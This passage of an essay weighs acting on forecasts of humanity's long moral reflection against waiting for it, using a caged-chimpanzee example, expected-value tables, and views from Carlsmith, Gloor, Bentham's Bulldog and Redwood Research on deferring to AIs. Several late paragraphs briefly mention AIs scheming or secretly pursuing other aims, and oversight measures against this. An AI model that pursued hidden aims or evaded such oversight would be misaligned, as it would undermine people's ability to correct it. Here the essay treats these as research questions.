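Suppose opinion is turning against the cages mainly because people are getting richer. The trend might have an 80% chance of occurring if reflection would condemn the cages and a 60% chance if it wouldn't. Someone who started out 50% confident that reflection would condemn them should then move only to 57%. If better information and arguments were the main cause, the 60% might instead be 20%, and she should move to 80%. That is still just short of the 83% needed to act when a mistake would do five times as much harm as a success would do good.

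Researchers can look for signs that a moral trend follows information and argument rather than what becomes easy, fashionable or safe to believe. If people whose jobs depend on an animal laboratory turn against caging animals after learning about captivity, self-interest can't explain the change. If the change survives a recession, wealth is a less likely cause. If people in countries with different religions and political systems give up the same view after learning the same facts, local fashion is also a less likely cause.

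Extrapolating from past moral change would leave out considerations that no society has thought of yet, even if forecasters could perfectly distinguish changes driven by reasoning from changes driven by fashion. A forecaster in 1800 with that ability might have predicted the end of slavery, but she would have had little chance of predicting that people would come to care about sustainability.

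## Should one act on a shortcut's answer or let the reflection run?

A forecaster who can't foresee a new moral idea can at least wait for someone to have it. In the running +1/−5 example, where doing nothing pays 0, a forecast of 70% makes acting now worth −0.80. If waiting reveals the truth, people will act only when the answer is "yes", and waiting is worth

0.70 × 1 + 0.30 × 0 = 0.70

before the cost of delay. Someone who trusts a truncated answer and puts "yes" at 95% sees much less to gain. She values acting now at 0.70 and waiting at 0.95, so she would pay at most 0.25 to wait. Her overconfidence makes her too willing to act, and too unwilling to pay for the reflection that would correct her.

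The figure of 0.70 assumes that the reflection always ends in the right answer. If it is sometimes wrong, equally often in both directions, waiting is worth less:

| Chance that the reflection is right | Value of waiting |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.70 |
| 90% | 0.48 |
| 80% | 0.26 |
| 70% | 0.04 |
| 60% | 0 |

Below about 68%, the action would still have a negative expected value after a "yes" from the reflection, so people would do nothing regardless of the result.

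Opinions differ on how reliable a real reflection would be. In an online exchange, Wei Dai guessed that humanity would lose more than half of its future's potential value to bad deliberation, while Christiano guessed about 20%. Dai suspects that people reason as well as they do partly because they compete with one another, and that their standards might drift if the competition stopped. If we treat the two estimated losses, very loosely, as chances of a wrong answer, waiting is worth 0.26 on Christiano's view and nothing on Dai's.

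The loss from delay varies even more. In the same exchange, Christiano estimated that putting off the settlement of space would lose about a billionth of its value per year, so a thousand years of reflection would lose only a millionth. But a chimpanzee already in a cage could spend the rest of her life there while people reflect, so "doing nothing" does not have a value of 0 for her.

### Would anyone able to protect the reflection still need it?

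A long reflection needs protection from influences that would spoil it, such as a catastrophe or mass manipulation, without blocking those that would improve it, such as a good argument. The forum writer steven0461 guessed that any intelligence able to provide such protection would already understand how to extrapolate people's values, and could calculate much of the answer without running the reflection.

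Suppose an AI keeps the world stable while people reflect, and someone complains that she has less influence than others just because she hates posting on Facebook. If the AI corrects for this and every other reasonable complaint, steven0461 argues, it is really carrying out coherent extrapolated volition, and the people are acting out the result. If it doesn't, the people who post the most may end up deciding the future.

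Another participant replied that an AI could run a civilisation as a kind of story, written without a plan by following what the characters decide. The AI could predict the ending early, use the prediction to improve the story, and only summarise any parts that nobody should have to live through. The characters' own thoughts would still determine their decisions. steven0461 had asked whether some process could reach the same answer with less suffering or waste. The participant doesn't really dispute that one could, since the AI would have a good forecast almost from the start, but would still let the story run because the people in it are real and are continuing their own history.

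A stronger objection is that protecting a process can be easier than predicting its result. A chess arbiter can enforce the rules without knowing who will win. An AI could prevent nuclear war and obvious brainwashing without knowing what people will decide about chimpanzees. The Facebook complaint is harder because people disagree about what the rules should be, and the choice of rules could change the result.

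Manipulation raises the same difficulty. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith points out in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* that nobody has a well-developed account of which ways of influencing people are manipulative. A very capable AI might know that people would give opposite answers depending on how it explained a case, so it couldn't settle the matter by asking them. This supports steven0461's premise that a good protector would need a deep understanding of how people should change their minds.

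But the argument is only that someone with this understanding could take shortcuts, and nobody has it yet. It therefore doesn't support the shortcuts available now, and it is some reason to think that a long reflection begun today would be poorly protected too.

### What people might gain by living through it

Legitimacy is one reason to hold a real reflection even if a good forecast were available. People who argue against a ban on the cages and lose have at least had the chance to persuade others. If an AI tells them that they would have agreed with the ban after a thousand years of reflection, they can contest only the forecast.

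In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) says he thinks people overrate this concern. He argues that voters already hand power to representatives, and that when a decision affects vastly more beings than there are humans, its quality may matter more than who made it. As a compromise, he suggests that humans keep control of the resources near Earth. The comparison with representatives is weaker than it looks, because voters can dismiss a representative who misjudges what they want.

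Taking part in the reflection may also affect which values people form. Lukas Gloor, in *The "Moral Uncertainty" Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated*, imagines someone reflecting in a comfortable mansion with an AI adviser while the outside world is paused. Many people commit to a cause because they feel desperate about a real problem, and in the mansion no problem is urgent. A simulated reflection that removed every hardship might therefore lead to different values from one people lived through, though it isn't obvious which would be better.

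The most practical benefit of letting the reflection run is discovery. A forecast can account for the chance of an unforeseen discovery, but it can't produce one. If people spend 20 years thinking about the cages, someone may develop a way to test treatments without chimpanzees, which would remove the conflict between animals and patients. The 0.70 figure leaves this out because it is based on people still having the same two options when they finish reflecting.

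### Is there one endpoint to wait for?

The case for waiting is strongest if every good process of reflection would reach the same conclusions. Carlsmith has argued elsewhere that they may not. He examines the view that something is valuable for a person if, and because, she would value it after an ideal process of reflection. Anyone who holds this view has to specify the process.

Suppose the process gives her all the relevant facts. No human brain could hold them, so Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. This being wants to fill the world with tiny mirrors that compute something humans have no concept of, and insists that creating a world of happy puppies instead would be a terrible mistake. Carlsmith can't say whether it sees something precious that he is missing or has simply become an alien.

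Even complete information may leave the result indeterminate, because facts alone don't settle how to weigh conflicting values. The order of events could also matter. Carlsmith describes a novel that contains no falsehoods but regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist who knows this has to decide whether her ideal reflection includes reading it. If she reads it, she will think it opened her eyes; otherwise she will go on thinking of it as brainwashing.

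She could let her present self choose the process, but her present self may be undecided or choose badly. If she leaves the choice to her idealized self, the definition becomes circular, because she needs the process to find out what that self would choose. She could require that the person the process produces approve of it, but this excludes very little, since someone brainwashed into caring only about paperclips would approve of the brainwashing. She could have ten copies of herself spend a thousand years checking each step, but then she could ask why she didn't use a hundred, or who would check the copies' work.

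Carlsmith's remaining objection is that the view makes people too passive. Someone might resolve to do whatever she would do if she were fully informed, and then become fully informed. When she asks herself what to do, the answer is "whatever you would do now". At some point she has to choose instead of trying to find out what she would choose.

Carlsmith concludes that people should treat their hypothetical selves as advisers they can trust to different degrees or reject. Such advice can still be useful. He doubts that many of his possible idealized selves would want to spend their lives eating bricks, so he can rule that out even if they disagree about much else. His objections do much more damage to the hope that a definition of idealized reflection will settle every question than to the use of reflection to avoid clear mistakes.

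Gloor reaches a similar position by imagining that a person repeated her reflection several times. If small changes in the set-up led her to confidently adopt very different values, then her values are under-defined, meaning that nothing about her now determines which set is hers. Some people argue for deferring to reflection anyway, because they will find the single endpoint if there is one, and otherwise they lose nothing because all the outcomes are equally good. Gloor accepts this for people who have no firm convictions. But someone who already cares deeply about ending animal captivity could lose that commitment just because of the order in which she heard the arguments. If she defers, she is committing to trust the procedure more than her convictions.

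Christiano has also remarked that preferences may evolve in a path-dependent way. A bag of balls shows how this could happen without anyone noticing. The bag starts with one white ball and one black ball, and someone repeatedly draws a ball at random and returns it with another of the same colour. After thousands of draws, the share of white balls hardly changes, which can look like convergence on a right answer. But a new bag would settle at a different share, because every final share from 0 to 100% is equally likely. The early draws affect the result most. If each argument that persuades people makes them more receptive to similar arguments, a long reflection could work the same way, and its participants would see only one of the possible outcomes.

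How people deliberate can affect whether this happens. In one formal theory of democratic deliberation, short-sighted discussion has no determinate long-run outcome, while debate leads to the same compromise whatever path it takes. But the same problem can arise in choosing the rules, since people who prefer different outcomes may prefer different rules.

### Reporting a spread of endpoints

If good reflections might reach different answers, a forecast of 70% for "yes" is ambiguous. It could mean that every good reflection would give the same answer, and that there is a 70% chance this answer is "yes". Running one reflection would then settle the question, and waiting would be worth 0.70, as before.

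Or perhaps 70% of good reflections would end in "yes" and 30% in "no", depending on accidents along the way. Running one reflection would then reveal only how that one ended. If it ended in "yes", its participants would value the action at +1, think they had discovered the right answer, and feel the wait had been worthwhile. But that answer would have depended on accidents, and 30% of the reflections they could equally well have held would still have ended in "no". Taking all the reflections together, the action is still worth −0.80, so waiting has gained nothing.

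A shortcut's output should therefore include how much the endpoints vary as well as how uncertain its answer is. For example, it might give an 80% chance that nearly all good reflections would agree about the cages and a 20% chance that they would split. Someone with this information can look for an action that would count as seriously wrong at only a few endpoints. Suppose a more modest plan, such as allowing one closely supervised study, is worth +0.4 if "yes" is right and −0.2 if "no" is. If "yes" has a 70% chance of being right, the plan's expected value is +0.22, which is higher than that of either the original action or doing nothing.

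Bentham's Bulldog proposes a compromise of this kind for a world without moral facts. Suppose that after reflection half of humanity would want to maximise total welfare, 30% would judge actions by how they affect particular people, and 20% would count a new life as good only above a certain level of welfare. An AI would then act as if these views held seats in a parliament in those proportions. To allocate the seats, it would need to forecast the share of people who would hold each view.

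### Safeguards for acting on an estimate

People who can't wait for a reflection to finish can limit the damage from a bad estimate by taking steps they can undo. If they forecast a 70% chance that the reflection would endorse an action, the action breaks even when the loss from a mistake is 0.70/0.30, or about 2.3, times the gain from being right. If a trial period let them stop before the loss reached that level, acting would be better than doing nothing.

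However, a legal right to reverse a step helps only if someone notices the mistake and still regards it as one. If the step changes people's values, as the egoist novel does, there may be nobody left who wants to reverse it. Closing a laboratory for a year is fairly safe in this respect, though it may delay a treatment. Giving everyone an AI adviser that slowly changes their moral views is riskier, even if they can switch it off.

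Running several reflections from different starting points tests for path dependence. If 70% of good reflections end in "yes" and 30% in "no", two independent reflections will disagree 42% of the time. If there is only one endpoint and both reach it, they will always agree. Five reflections that all agree would multiply the odds of a single endpoint, relative to the 70/30 split, by about six. Gloor imagines running this test with simulated copies of one's younger self, each meeting the same philosophers in a different order. As with panels and simulations, the calculation works only if the reflections are independent.

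If we give people more time and see whether they keep their answer, we are testing for something else. This can show that a reflection wasn't finished, but a very stable answer can still be one of many possible endpoints. The share of white balls in the bag, for example, would easily pass this test.

The last safeguard is to check forecasts over longer and longer periods. The two forecasters described earlier agreed that people reverse 10% of their one-hour answers within a week, but after a year one would still expect 10% and the other about 18%. On 400 questions, that is about 40 reversals against 71, so a one-year study would rarely fail to show which forecast was better. The study would be well worth running, because the +1/−5 action is a bad bet if the reversal rate is above one in six. But it couldn't rule out a consideration that takes 50 years to find.

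Carlsmith suggests letting AIs reflect on their values, and perhaps even modify themselves, in a securely contained setting where researchers can study the results. This could provide many more runs than human panels can. He warns that we never get the kind of feedback in ethics that we get in science, so a conclusion might be wrong even if all the runs agreed on it. He also thinks people don't have to plan the whole future now and should focus on taking the next few steps well. That makes the standard easier to meet, as long as none of those steps permanently closes off the alternatives.

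### How far could AI shorten the wait?

Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* suggests that AIs about as capable as top human experts might run more than 30 times as fast as people. At 30 times human speed, a thousand years of thought would take about 33 years. Bentham's Bulldog's *Can AI do philosophy?* expects AI to make faster progress in philosophy than in experimental science, because philosophers mostly don't need to wait for experiments. Arguments about what freedom is worth may not need experiments, but questions about what ten years of captivity do to a chimpanzee, or whether another way of testing a treatment will work, are more likely to need them.

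Bentham's Bulldog gives about 60% odds that people could in principle build AIs that find the right answers to important moral questions. Even if AIs couldn't find them, he thinks they would probably get closer than humans. One of his proposals is a ladder in which human philosophers grade AIs on the quality of their reasoning, the best AIs grade the next generation, and so on. This relies on people being able to recognise better philosophy than they can produce. He admits that the ladder might lead in several directions if the ideal Kantian reasons just as well as the ideal utilitarian. It would then produce excellent arguments for a range of conclusions.

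Another proposal, which he credits to Carl Shulman, is to train several superintelligent AIs to reason in different ways. For example, some might give more weight to intuition and others to simplicity. Researchers would see which AIs did best on questions with checkable answers, in fields such as mathematics and forecasting, and then ask those AIs the moral questions. This is a more ambitious version of checking forecasts over short periods, and it has the same weakness. The best way to reason about physics may not be the best way to reason about cages, especially if the moral answer depends on starting from the right intuitions.

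He would most trust conclusions on which different AIs and methods converge. But he also expects AIs to pick up human intuitions from their training text, so their agreement, like that of simulated panels, may only reflect a shared source.

Bentham's Bulldog would hand most important decisions to AIs only after people had strong evidence that the AIs weren't secretly pursuing other aims, were good at philosophy, and had done well with lower-stakes decisions such as running a company. The AIs should also be willing to change their values, but only for good reasons. This last condition raises steven0461's problem again, because whoever checks it must distinguish good reasons from merely persuasive ones.

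He argues for accepting the risk because he thinks humans left in charge would probably waste the future. He guesses that a world run on a compromise between reasonable moral views would have less than a tenth of the value of the best possible one, and that a world with no moral guidance would have less than a tenth of that. If he is right, never acting on a shortcut could lose more than 99% of what is possible. But by the same guesses, even a handover to reasonable but mistaken views would lose over 90%.

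Redwood Research proposes a different division of work for an emergency, in which AIs take over safety research and strategy while humans keep control of long-term decisions about values, such as how to govern Earth and what to do with the resources of space. It would use AIs only slightly more capable than the job requires, because less capable ones are easier to oversee and less likely to be scheming. If the handover starts well and the project has perhaps a month's lead over its rivals, Redwood Research puts the chance that the AIs manage the risks at over 90%. It also warns that a rushed handover would be very dangerous, and it would much prefer to buy more time.

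The two proposals are closer in the short term than they first appear. Bentham's Bulldog mainly argues about whether to hand decisions over to AIs, not when, and he wants people to spend a period making most high-stakes decisions in consultation with AIs before handing over all of them. During that period, AIs could suggest considerations that people had missed and help prevent disasters, and people could still decide to keep reflecting.
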